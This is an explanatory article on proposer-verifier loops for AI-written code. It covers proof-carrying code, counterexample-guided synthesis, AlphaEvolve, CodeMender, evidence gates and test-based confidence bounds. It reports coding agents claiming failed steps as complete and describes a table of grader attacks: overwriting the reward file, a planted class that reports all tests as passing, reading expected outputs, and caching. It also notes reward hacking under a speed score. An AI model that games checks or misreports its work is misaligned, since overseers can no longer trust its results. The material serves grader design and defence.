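# Proposer-verifier loops for AI-written code

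## What a proposer-verifier loop is

In a proposer-verifier loop, one system, the proposer, writes a change to a program, and a separate verifier accepts or rejects it. The proposer is now usually a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text, which lets it write code from a description of a task. The verifier can be almost anything that gives a yes or no answer. Often it is a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. It can also be a proof checker, a second language model that reads the code, or a person. When the verifier rejects a change, the reason usually goes back to the proposer, which tries again.

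Programmers worked in roughly this way long before AI wrote any code. In many projects, a developer opens a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes to the shared code, instead of editing that code directly. Automated tests run on the changes, colleagues read them, and someone merges them or sends them back. A language model can take the developer's place and write changes much faster than colleagues can read them, which makes the check much more important.

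### The loop in notation

Let $t$ be the task and $s$ the specification, meaning the statement of correct behaviour against which the verifier judges. On attempt $k$ the proposer $P$ turns the task and the feedback from earlier attempts into a candidate, and the verifier $V$ gives a verdict on it:

$$c_k = P(t, f_1, \ldots, f_{k-1}), \qquad V(c_k, s) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

A rejection normally comes with new feedback $f_k$, such as a failing test or an error message. The loop stops at the first acceptance or when the attempts run out. The proposer works from $t$, often a sentence or two of English, while the verifier works from $s$, and $t$ and $s$ need not agree.

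A verifier can err by accepting a wrong candidate (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). A verifier is sound if it never accepts a candidate that violates the specification, and complete if it accepts every candidate that meets it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

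Acceptance, soundness and completeness are all relative to the specification $s$, but a program is "in fact wrong" if it doesn't do what somebody wanted. Even a sound verifier can therefore produce false acceptances if $s$ leaves out part of what they wanted.

### A sorting function that drops duplicates

Suppose someone asks a language model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the model answers with one line of Python:

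`return sorted(set(xs))`

Turning the list into a set removes duplicates, so the input [2,2,1] produces [1,2] instead of [1,2,2]. The output is always sorted, so a hurried reader could easily think the line is correct.

Suppose the verifier is a suite of three tests, which expect [3,1,2] to become [1,2,3], [5] to stay [5], and the empty list to stay empty. The candidate passes all three, so the verifier accepts it and the function goes into the codebase. This is a false acceptance. Every test worked correctly, but the suite covered too little of what sorting means.

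If we add a fourth test, which expects [2,2,1] to become [1,2,2], the same candidate fails. The verifier rejects it and returns a counterexample, a concrete input on which the candidate behaves incorrectly. Given the counterexample, the proposer removes the conversion to a set and writes `return sorted(xs)`, which passes all four tests.

A single mistake in the specification can also cause both kinds of error. If the fourth test had mistakenly given [1,2] as the expected result, the suite would reject the correct function and accept the faulty one.

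One can state the requirement once for all inputs instead of listing cases. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a review of methods for generating programs automatically, gives the usual formulation, which is that the output must be a permutation of the input and must be ordered. The faulty function's output is ordered but is not a permutation of the input. If the first condition instead said that the output has "the same elements as the input", and "same elements" meant the same set, the faulty function would pass, because [2,2,1] and [1,2] contain the same two numbers. Arnania and colleagues describe work by the computer scientist Isabella Dramnesc that avoids this problem by comparing multisets, which keep count of repeats.

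### Similar-looking methods

A proposer-verifier loop needs something separate from the model to decide whether an answer is accepted. A language model that only rereads and revises its own answer lacks this, and it may well overlook the same error while reading that it overlooked while writing. If the same model runs a test suite and the test results decide whether the code is accepted, the loop has a verifier.

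Majority voting draws many answers from a model and returns the most common one. It measures how often the answers agree, without checking them against a specification. If seven out of ten samples have the same bug, such as converting the list to a set, the vote returns a function with that bug.

Generative adversarial networks look closer, since they also pair a producer with a judge. A generator network makes samples, say pictures of faces, while a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones, and each trains against the other. But the discriminator judges resemblance to a body of data, and it keeps changing as training goes on. Its main use is to improve the generator, and developers commonly discard it afterwards. A verifier judges one candidate against a specification, usually stays fixed while the loop runs, and matters because of the verdict it gives on that candidate.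 (Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is a different scheme again.)

The verifier's verdicts can also be used to train the proposer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward is the verifier's verdict, the proposer gets better at producing code the verifier accepts, including any incorrect code it accepts by mistake.

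### Proof-carrying code

Two older lines of research worked out most of the logic of the loop before language models could program. The first began with a security problem. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) asked how an operating system's kernel, which has privileged access to the machine, could safely run code from an untrusted source. Their main case was the packet filter, a short routine that an application gives the kernel to decide which incoming network packets the application wants. Running the filter inside the kernel is fast, but a faulty or malicious filter could overwrite the kernel's own memory.

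In their scheme the supplier of the code must attach a proof that it is safe. The designers of the kernel first publish a safety policy. For packet filters it had four rules:

- the filter reads only the packet and a small scratch memory;
- it writes only to the scratch memory;
- all its jumps go forward, so it cannot run forever;
- it leaves certain processor registers alone.

The supplier writes the filter in machine code and derives from it a logical formula, the safety predicate, whose truth guarantees that no run of the code breaks the policy. The derivation works backwards from the last instruction and adds a condition at every memory access. A load from address $a$, for example, adds the condition that $a$ is readable. The safety predicate states that $Pre \Rightarrow VC_0$ for all register values and memory contents, where $Pre$ is what the kernel guarantees about the inputs (such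 as that a packet is at least 64 bytes long) and $VC_0$ is the condition accumulated from the last instruction back to the first. The supplier proves this formula and ships the proof with the code.

When the code arrives, the kernel computes the predicate itself from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it. Tampering therefore can't get unsafe code accepted. Changing the code normally changes the predicate, so the old proof no longer works. If someone changes both the code and the proof so that the check passes, the new code is also safe.

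Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when no programmer had to step in. Their checker, about five pages of C, took between about 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds to check one. The untrusted side therefore does the hard work, while the side that has to be right does only a small, quick check. The result still depends on the trusted base, which is the software and hardware assumed to be correct without being checked. Here it includes the proof checker, the rules that generate the predicate, and the processor, which has to behave as formally described.

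The scheme is sound relative to its policy, and Necula and Lee state a theorem to that effect. It is not complete, because it rejects a safe filter if the supplier cannot find a proof. The policy covers only safety and places no condition on the filter's final result, so a filter that selects the wrong packets can still pass. A version of the faulty sorting function that stayed within its permitted memory would also satisfy this kind of policy.

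The 1996 design is a single pass, with no feedback after a rejection. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, rebuilt it as a loop around a language model. The model writes code and a proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user's own machine checks them and returns any error messages to the model, which gets up to five attempts. In the one case they studied, GPT-4 had to write a function that joins a file name to a folder's path without letting a name such as "../../etc/passwd" reach files outside the folder. Its first attempt passed by adding preconditions that require any caller to supply a harmless name. Kamran and colleagues had to check separately that these preconditions did not contradict one another, because a function that nobody can legally call verifies trivially. A single task is almost no evidence about success rates, but it shows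 that the 1996 division of labour can carry over to a language model.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Proof-carrying code left open what a proposer should do after a rejection. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, built a system in which each rejection narrows the next proposal. The programmer writes two things: a plain, slow program that serves as the specification, and a "sketch" of a fast program with holes where the difficult constants belong. The system then looks for hole values $h$ that make the two agree on every input $x$:

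$$\exists h \; \forall x: \; \text{spec}(x) = \text{sketch}(x, h)$$

One solver proposes values that make the sketch correct on the inputs collected so far, and a second solver searches all possible inputs for one on which the completed sketch fails.

One of their small examples marks the rightmost 0 in a binary word. The sketch is `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where `~` flips every bit, `&` keeps the 1s that both sides have in common, and each `??` is a hole. On four-bit words a run could go like this:

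1. The system picks a starting input at random, say 0101. Its rightmost 0 is in the second place from the right, so the correct answer is 0010.
2. The proposing solver finds that the values 0 and 2 give this answer. Flipping 0101 gives 1010, adding 2 to 0101 gives 0111, and the 1 they share is 0010.
3. The verifying solver finds that these values fail on 0000. The correct answer there is 0001, and the candidate returns 0010. It rejects the candidate and adds 0000 to the collection.
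4. The proposing solver now needs values that work on both inputs. The pair 0 and 1 does, the verifying solver finds no failure among the sixteen possible inputs, and the loop ends.

The procedure must terminate, because there are only finitely many inputs and each counterexample is a new one: every candidate is already correct on the inputs collected so far. In practice it stops long before it has collected every input. For one round of the AES encryption standard, the system had to fill in tables of 32,768 unknown bits, and it took 655 iterations. It spent about 13 minutes proposing and 66 minutes verifying, so verification can be the slower half of the loop. If no values fit the collected inputs, the system can report that no completion of the sketch is correct. The method later became known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, by Solar-Lezama,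 Jones and Bodík, extended it to programs that run several operations at once.

Acceptance is limited here too. The verifying solver can cover every input only because the system is restricted to finite programs, whose inputs have a fixed size. Solar-Lezama and colleagues used the system to complete a fast method for multiplying large integers, and it confirmed the result for 12-bit numbers. The method is correct for numbers of any length, but the programmer has to establish that separately.

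Most of these guarantees no longer hold when the proposer is a language model and the verifier is a test suite. A model that has just seen the counterexample [2,2,1] will probably handle it in its next attempt, but this isn't guaranteed, and the new code may break something else. The test suite checks only the cases its author thought of, rather than searching for new counterexamples.

### The share of code that AI writes

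The packet filters of 1996 were 8 to 47 instructions long. Large companies have since begun using language models in the loop to write everyday code. Google says that AI now generates 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent in the fall of 2025, and that human developers then review it, as The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the figure in April 2026 and called the workflow "truly agentic", according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers now supervise AI systems that work on their own, whereas they used to prompt for one completion at a time. At the AI company Anthropic, the model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according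 to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures measure different things, so they should not be read as a ranking. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers its figure conservative, partly because the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed. Google's figure covers only new code at Google. No one has measured the share across the industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes. The closest figure it gives comes from a survey by the company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

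Pichai has since said that the percentage is no longer a meaningful measure, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google introduced a coding agent named Argon, when engineers submitted 30 percent more changes and reversed about a third fewer. A reversed change is usually a false acceptance that somebody noticed, so the drop in reversals is better evidence about verification than the 75 percent figure. However, it comes from a short before-and-after comparison and doesn't include false acceptances that nobody has noticed yet.

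The volume of code is a problem for the verifier, whatever the exact share. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but all of that code still has to be checked, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they can merge.

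## How loops for coding agents are arranged

A company setting up an automated reviewer like Anthropic's can choose whether it only reads the change or also runs the program, whether it gives reasons for its verdict, and whether its objections are binding or merely logged. How far an acceptance can be trusted depends largely on five choices: what the reviewer sees, what it returns, what follows a rejection, what an acceptance triggers, and who may write to the tests, the environment and the records.

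### What the verifier sees

A verifier needs at least the change itself, usually as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. A diff is quick to read but leaves out the code around it. A reviewer who sees only the line `return sorted(set(xs))` can't tell whether other code needs the duplicates that `set` removes. With the whole repository, the reviewer might find another function that computes a median from the sorted list. The median of [2,2,1] is 2, but removing the duplicate leaves [1,2], whose median is 1.5. A verifier that runs the program can try [2,2,1] instead of reasoning through the code, but it learns only about the inputs it tries, and it has to execute code that nobody has approved yet.

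Showing the verifier more material can also make its judgments worse, especially if the proposer wrote that material. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) measured this with agents that generate video clips and a judge model that decides whether each clip meets the request. When the judge also read the agent's log, which held little more than a plan and the word "success", it ended up accepting every clip, although only 28 percent were right. Without the log, the share that were right rose to 86 percent. A larger judge wrongly accepted 25 percent of failed clips when it read the plain log, and 69 percent when the log also contained a smaller judge's verdict. These figures may not carry over to code, which is easier to check because it can be run, but coding agents make the same kind of claims about their own work.

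An agent's claim that it has finished a task is a poor guide to whether it has. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on 69 programming projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests in which the agent keeps building on its own code. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. The grader failed 57 percent of the steps reported this way, not much better than the 65 percent for all steps.

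*Adversarial Cooperation In Code Synthesis* (2025), from the payments company Block, describes the company's own loop. A "player" model writes the code, and a "coach" model compares it with a page of requirements, disregarding the player's report of what it has finished. Both models start every turn without the conversation from earlier turns.

### What the verifier returns

For the faulty sorting function, a verifier could return the single word "rejected", the counterexample [2,2,1], or a critique such as "converting the list to a set discards repeats, so sort the list directly".

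A one-bit pass/fail result doesn't show why the code failed, but it also gives the proposer the least help in fitting its code to the check. A counterexample is hard to dispute, since anyone can rerun it, but it covers only one input, and a proposer could answer it with a special case for [2,2,1]. A critique can identify the underlying cause, or a missing feature that no test covers, but it can also be wrong and lead the proposer to break correct code.

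Block tested its loop with and without the coach's feedback on one task, building a viewer for code repositories. With the feedback, the loop met every requirement after five passes. Without it, the player found things to improve in each of four rounds, but the final program could not load a repository. Block ran each version only once and judged its own tool. In the same comparison, an ordinary agent called goose scored 4.5 out of 5 in about 7 minutes, while the loop scored 5 out of 5 in about 3 hours, so the gain from the coach was small for the time it took.

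Sometimes a verifier can't return a verdict, perhaps because the test machine crashed. If the loop counts this as a rejection, the proposer starts repairing code that may be correct, and if the loop counts it as an acceptance, unchecked code gets through. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which sets out guarantees for such loops, therefore treats "your artifact is wrong" and "I cannot tell" as separate answers.

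### What follows a rejection

The simplest response to a failed candidate is to discard it and draw a fresh sample. The new attempt doesn't inherit the old one's mistakes, and models vary enough between attempts for this to help. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1 percent of its runs, but it solved 27.5 percent of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Resampling also loses whatever was right about the old candidate, which is wasteful if only one line was wrong.

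A revision keeps the old code and adds the verifier's feedback. This works well when the code is nearly right, but it can trap the proposer in a poor design. A population search keeps many candidates, including imperfect ones, and builds new candidates from them. Handing the problem to a person makes sense when the automatic options have run out, since a person's time is usually the scarcest resource in the loop.

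A loop may also let a rejected action go ahead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several settings for agents that carry out actions such as cancelling a reservation. In one, the system recorded the verifier's objection but let the action proceed. In another, the agent could redraft up to two times, but the action went ahead even if the last draft failed. Only the strictest setting blocked the action and ended the episode.

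The following pseudocode describes a loop that revises, with a limited budget and a rule for stopping:

```
run_loop(task, spec, max_attempts):
    feedback = []
    for k = 1 to max_attempts:
        candidate = propose(task, feedback)
        verdict, reason = verify(candidate, spec, time_limit)
        if verdict == ACCEPT:
            return candidate
        if verdict == CANNOT_TELL:
            return ask_human(candidate, reason)
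        add reason to feedback
    return ask_human(candidate, "budget spent")
```

The loop can end in three ways, and it accepts a candidate in only one of them. Running out of attempts doesn't make the last candidate pass. None of the conditions depend on the proposer's own opinion of its work. If we delete the line that adds to the feedback, the same code draws fresh samples instead of revising.

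The budget also tells the operator the worst case in advance. If a proposal costs at most $c_P$, a check costs at most $c_V$, and the limit is $N$ attempts, the loop spends at most

$$N \, (c_P + c_V)$$

before it stops or calls a person. With ten attempts (Block's usual limit), 50 cents per proposal and 10 cents per check, that is 6 dollars. The bound depends on the time limit in `verify`, because one candidate that never finishes running would otherwise hold up the loop forever. *Bounded Loops* proves a bound of this sort for whole networks of connected loops, on the condition that they draw on one global budget for repairs.

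### What an acceptance triggers

Accepting a candidate may just mean keeping it under consideration. If the candidate is wrong, the loop wastes some computing time on it, but a later check can still remove it.

Merging is more serious, because other people and programs start to rely on the code. In the chained projects of Zeng and colleagues, agents passed 70.2 percent of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1 percent of those that followed a failed one. Some projects are harder throughout, which probably explains part of the gap. But each step also starts from the previous step's code, so a fault that gets through can break later work.

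An acceptance can also serve as a training reward, and a false acceptance then affects the proposer's later code too. A verifier good enough for choosing between candidates may therefore be too weak for deciding what to merge, and even less suitable for providing rewards.

### Who may write to the tests, the environment and the records

If the proposer of the faulty sorting function can edit the test suite, it can delete the test that uses a list with duplicates. If it controls the environment, it can replace the program that runs the tests. If it can write to the records, it can enter "passed". Any of these would make the verdict worthless, however good the original tests were.

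Zeng and colleagues built their grader on the assumption that the code it runs may be hostile. After each step it works as follows:

1. A separate container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, receives a copy of the agent's workspace.
2. The grader builds the program from its source code and ignores any ready-made executable the agent left behind.
3. It runs the program under an unprivileged account, which can neither read the expected outputs nor write to the file that holds the reward.
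4. It shuts down the agent's remaining processes and only then computes the reward.

The reward is zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than the grader expects, or if grading takes too long, so an agent can't pass by preventing tests from running.

Zeng and colleagues arrived at many of these rules by attacking early versions of their own graders. Four of the attacks that worked were:

| Attack | Effect on the early grader | Fix |
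|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrites the reward file | The step passed | The score travels through a channel the agent cannot write to |
| A planted class reports every test as passing | The step passed | The grader loads its own test runner first |
| A program opens the file of expected outputs | 62 of 133 cases passed | Only the administrator account can read the file |
| A cache returns stored outputs for repeated inputs | An encryption function ran 194 times faster (the reference solution managed 38) | The grader changes the inputs on every timed call |

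Separation stops the first three attacks, which interfere with the grader or read its secrets. The cache attack exploits a weakness in the measurement without breaking any permission, so the developers had to change the measurement to stop it.

Our sorting function, `return sorted(set(xs))`, doesn't need an attack to pass the three original tests either. It passes them in a sealed container just as it would on the proposer's own machine. Separation protects the test results from tampering but doesn't improve the tests. Zeng and colleagues accept that some of their graders may still miss a fault or reject correct behaviour. Separation also adds the container software and the permission system to the trusted base.

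Hidden tests can catch errors that the public tests miss, which permissions on the reward file cannot do. In one project on web page layout, a program written by Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden ones, so the agent had little chance of noticing the error through its own checks.

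The same division can extend to the people and models that work on the code. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the worker model edits files but cannot approve its own work, and the reviewer model judges the result but cannot repair it. Only a program called the State Gateway may update the official record of the task. It checks that the report, the review and the code belong together, but not whether the code is correct.

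This division doesn't make the reviewer's judgement independent. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that a fresh context can reduce a verifier's confirmation bias but doesn't make the verifier independent of the organisation that runs it. Two copies of one model may also misunderstand the task in the same way, even if they can write to different files.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a population search in which the verifier returns a score. The user starts with a complete program, which can be crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The user also writes a function named `evaluate`, which runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers to maximise. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens in each round:

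1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt together with their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. A language model proposes a diff, in which each entry gives a passage of code to find and the passage that replaces it. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
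4. The system applies the diff and runs `evaluate`, usually with easy tests first, so that bad candidates drop out before the expensive ones.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

A candidate program doesn't have to be right the first time. AlphaEvolve's database is designed to keep varied programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that is useful in a later one. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the starting program to find its method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. The method uses 48 multiplications, while the best comparable method since 1969 had used 49.

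What a high score shows depends on `evaluate`. For many of the mathematical problems, the function can check the answer completely. For example, if the goal is to find a large graph with some property, the function builds the graph, tests for the property and returns the graph's size. For matrix multiplication, the function rounded the numbers in each candidate to integers or half-integers so that a high score meant an exact method and not a close approximation. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

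Engineering problems need more caution. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a scheduling rule the system found had run in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average. The system also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. The score was enough to keep this change in the search, but the change had to pass a further verification that the circuit still worked correctly before it could go into a new chip.

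Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Customers write their own evaluators. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends evaluating code in three stages. The first checks the code's syntax and structure without running its main logic, and code that fails receives an enormous penalty, such as minus one trillion. The second runs functional tests in an isolated environment and counts how many pass. The third measures qualities such as speed.

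With the four-test suite, the faulty sorting function would pass three tests and earn partial credit, which is useful in a search because a small change to the function would correct it. The three-test suite would miss the fault, and a search for speed could make the problem worse. Converting a list with many repeats to a set makes it shorter and therefore quicker to sort, so the search would tend to favor the faulty version. Selecting for the fault in this way would be a simple form of reward hacking.

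Novikov and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs an automatic score, which rules out tasks that require manual experiments.

### CodeMender

A security patch has no obvious score to maximise. It should close a hole and leave the rest of the program's behaviour alone, and most of that behaviour may never have appeared in a written specification. Google DeepMind's CodeMender therefore combines several verifiers, each of which covers part of the question. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, describe the process:

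1. The agent uses a debugger, a code browser and other tools to look for the cause of the vulnerability. In one case the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, but the real mistake lay elsewhere, in how the program kept track of nested XML elements.
2. The agent writes a patch.
3. Program-analysis tools examine it. Some inspect the code without running it, some run it on large numbers of generated inputs (fuzzing), and some compare how the old and new versions behave (differential testing).
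4. A language model acts as critic and points out differences between the original and the modified code that might break something. Another model can judge whether the two versions still do the same job. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch.
5. Human researchers review every patch that survives, and only then does it go to the project that maintains the software.

The old program largely serves as the specification here, as the slow reference program did in counterexample-guided synthesis. It is a less exact specification, because a good patch must change what the program does on malicious inputs. Someone still has to decide which differences are part of the repair and which are new faults. This is presumably one reason for using a critic that can read code and for keeping people at the end of the process.

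In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. This shows that the whole arrangement can produce patches that outside developers accept. Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches human reviewers rejected, so we can't tell from this result how good the automatic checks are by themselves.

The version of CodeMender that Google Cloud now offers to customers has an extra check before it writes any patch. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the system builds the program and tries to exploit the suspected vulnerability. A working exploit shows that the original code is unsafe, so this step filters out false alarms. The commands run on the customer's own machine, where sandboxing is optional, so a customer can choose weaker isolation than the benchmark grader enforces. Google Cloud says developers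 still review and approve each patch before it enters the codebase.

### Proof-or-Stop

A person who approves a patch relies on a record that the checks passed, but that record can be accurate and still useless. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* gives the example of a correct test attached to the wrong commit (saved version of the code). An agent might write `return sorted(xs)`, pass all four tests, and then change the line to `return sorted(set(xs))` to tidy it before merging. The task is still labeled "tested", but the tests ran on the earlier version.

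Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, built a control layer to prevent this. Their method treats labels such as "reviewed", "tested" and "ready to merge" as mere claims. A task can advance only on fresh evidence that a machine can check and that belongs to the current state of the source code. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which sets out a similar design, gives the condition for closing a task as a formula:

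$$\text{close}(G) \Rightarrow \forall q \in E_{req} \; \exists e \in E(G): \; e.\text{claim} = q \,\land\, e.\text{version} = H(G) \,\land\, e.\text{result} = \text{pass}$$

Here $G$ is the task, $E_{req}$ is the set of claims that need evidence, $E(G)$ is the evidence so far, and $H(G)$ identifies the current version. Every required claim needs a passing result for exactly this version. Applied to the sorting function, a gate of this kind works like this:

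1. The agent writes `return sorted(xs)` and the tests pass. The system stores a record with the claim "tested", version A and the result "pass".
2. The agent changes the line to `return sorted(set(xs))`, which creates version B.
3. The agent asks to close the task. The gate finds no passing test record for version B and refuses.
4. The tests run again on version B. The test with duplicates fails, and the task stays open.

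If the suite had contained only the three original tests, version B would have passed in step 4, and the gate would have accepted the faulty function even though the evidence was fresh. Huang and colleagues say explicitly that by "proof" they mean evidence that a gate can admit under a stated trust model, not a demonstration that the program is correct.

Their main experiment was an ablation, which removes or changes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. It comprised 9,240 cells, or individual runs under different conditions. The comparisons below each used 1,800 injected cells per arrangement, apparently runs with a deliberately planted fault. Huang and colleagues counted how often a loop amplified a fault into code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones:

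| Arrangement | Such failures in 1,800 cells |
|---|---|
| Simple loop with a computing budget | 31 |
| Loop with a reviewer whose verdict was not an enforced gate | 14 |
| Loop with review enforced as a gate | 2 |

The researchers pre-registered the comparison between the first and last rows, committing to it before they saw the results. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.5. The last two rows used nearly the same amount of computing, and Huang and colleagues conclude from them that the benefit comes from enforcing the review, not merely from adding a reviewer. The drop from 14 to 2 supports the value of enforcement. But the drop from 31 to 14, more than half of the total, occurred with a reviewer that could not block anything, so the reviewer itself probably mattered too.

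The failure was also rare in the simple loop, occurring in under 2 percent of the injected cells. All 9,240 cells come from 24 tasks and one family of models, so the results are much stronger evidence about those tasks than about software in general.

The system protects its records, called receipts, with a cryptographic key on the local machine. In the tamper tests, Huang and colleagues tried 18 classes of tampering on bundles of receipts, and the system rejected every altered bundle. The result covers only the kinds of tampering they tried. Someone who controlled the machine could presumably use the key to produce a valid receipt for a false claim. In a separate test, the loop ran unattended through 10 scenarios and never marked unfinished work as done.

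These tests don't measure the drawbacks of strict gates, which Zhao and colleagues found can be serious. They gave three systems 30 minutes for each of 20 bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of the 20. An agent with an independent reviewer succeeded in 11 of the 19 runs that could be scored, and LoopSkill, with its full set of gates and records, succeeded in 7 of 19. None of those 19 LoopSkill runs reached the system's own final confirmation, even when the code was right.

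The study is exploratory. Zhao and colleagues cut it from 140 planned runs to 60 after interim results were visible, and an exact test of the difference between LoopSkill and the agent with a reviewer gives p = 0.125, which is weak evidence. The study also doesn't measure how many false acceptances the gates prevented, so it shows their drawbacks but not their benefit. Still, soundness conflicts with completeness here, because a gate that refuses whenever the records are unclear will also refuse good work. Time spent on the records also leaves less time for writing code. Zhao and colleagues suggest moving the mechanical parts of the protocol out of the language model and into ordinary software.

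## Tests as the verifier

A passing test suite shows only that the program gave the expected results on the inputs tested, even if a gate like the one in *Proof-or-Stop* ensures that the tests ran on the current code. Any conclusion about other inputs needs further argument.

Programmers usually make this argument informally. If a function sorts [3,1,2] correctly, it will probably sort [6,4,5] too, since the code is unlikely to treat the two lists differently. The reasoning fails when the untried inputs differ from the tried ones in a way that affects the code's behavior. The faulty sorting function, `return sorted(set(xs))`, passed its three original tests because none of them contained a repeated number, and it would pass any further tests that also lacked one.

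### The 3/n bound

We can say more if the test inputs are a random sample of what the program will meet in real use. Suppose the program fails on a fraction $p$ of those inputs. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

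After $n$ passes and no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, so 300 passes put it below about 1 percent. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in $n$ patients, provided that $n$ is more than 30.

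The 95 percent figure means that a program that fails on more than 1 percent of real inputs would pass 300 random tests less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a program that passed is good, which also depends on how often the proposer writes bad code. The calculation also covers only one candidate, and a loop that tests many is more likely to accept a bad one.

Stronger claims require many more passing tests. It takes about 3,000 passes to support a failure rate of one in a thousand, and about 3 billion to support one in a billion, a level that engineers have sometimes required of life-critical systems.

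The faulty sorting function's chance of passing 300 random tests depends on how often real lists contain repeats. If 2 percent of them do, the chance is about 0.2 percent. If only 0.1 percent do, the chance is 74 percent. In the second case the function is still wrong, but the bound is correct because the true failure rate of 0.1 percent is well under 1 percent.

### When the bound does not apply

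The bound holds only for the pattern of use that the tests reflect. Suppose the 300 lists come from a program that sorts customer numbers, which never repeat. The faulty function passes every test and works in that program. If someone reuses it for exam marks, where most lists contain repeats, it will fail most of the time. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a way to estimate the bound when the mix of inputs in testing differs from the mix in operation. For a function in a shared codebase, though, the future mix may be unknown.

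Hand-picked tests don't support the bound on how often the program will fail in use, because they are not a random sample. Someone who writes 300 tests may have written 300 easy ones. But hand-picked tests can be much better than random ones at finding faults. A programmer who suspects that duplicates will cause trouble can confirm it with one test, whereas random sampling would need about a thousand on average if one list in a thousand has duplicates.

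The bound also fails if the proposer has seen the tests. A proposer that has the 300 inputs and their expected outputs could write a table of 300 answers, pass every test, and fail on every other list. The problem can also arise in an ordinary loop where the proposer isn't trying to cheat. Say the first version fails test 17, the loop returns the counterexample, and the revised version passes all 300 tests. The proposer has fitted the code to test 17, so these passes no longer support the 1 percent figure. To restore the bound, the operator would need 300 inputs that played no part in the revision.

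### Automated program repair

In the early 2010s, several research systems repaired bugs by making many small edits to a program and keeping any version that passed the tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined three of them: GenProg, RSRepair and AE. GenProg had reportedly repaired 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2 of the 105.

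The tests accepted all 414 of GenProg's reported patches, but only 110 gave correct output on the inputs in the test suite. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored the output. The test script for the PHP language was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a bad patch could crash the script in a way that counted as a pass.

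Most of the patches that did pass amounted to one deletion. They removed a line or block of code, or inserted a statement that made the program skip it. This was true of 104 of the 110 GenProg patches, 37 of the 44 from RSRepair and 22 of the 27 from AE.

Deletion worked because the suites were thin. Often only one test used a faulty feature, so removing the feature also removed the failure. One libtiff test showed that a check against integer overflow sometimes stopped the program when it shouldn't. No test covered the cases where the check should stop the program, so the systems deleted it and reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

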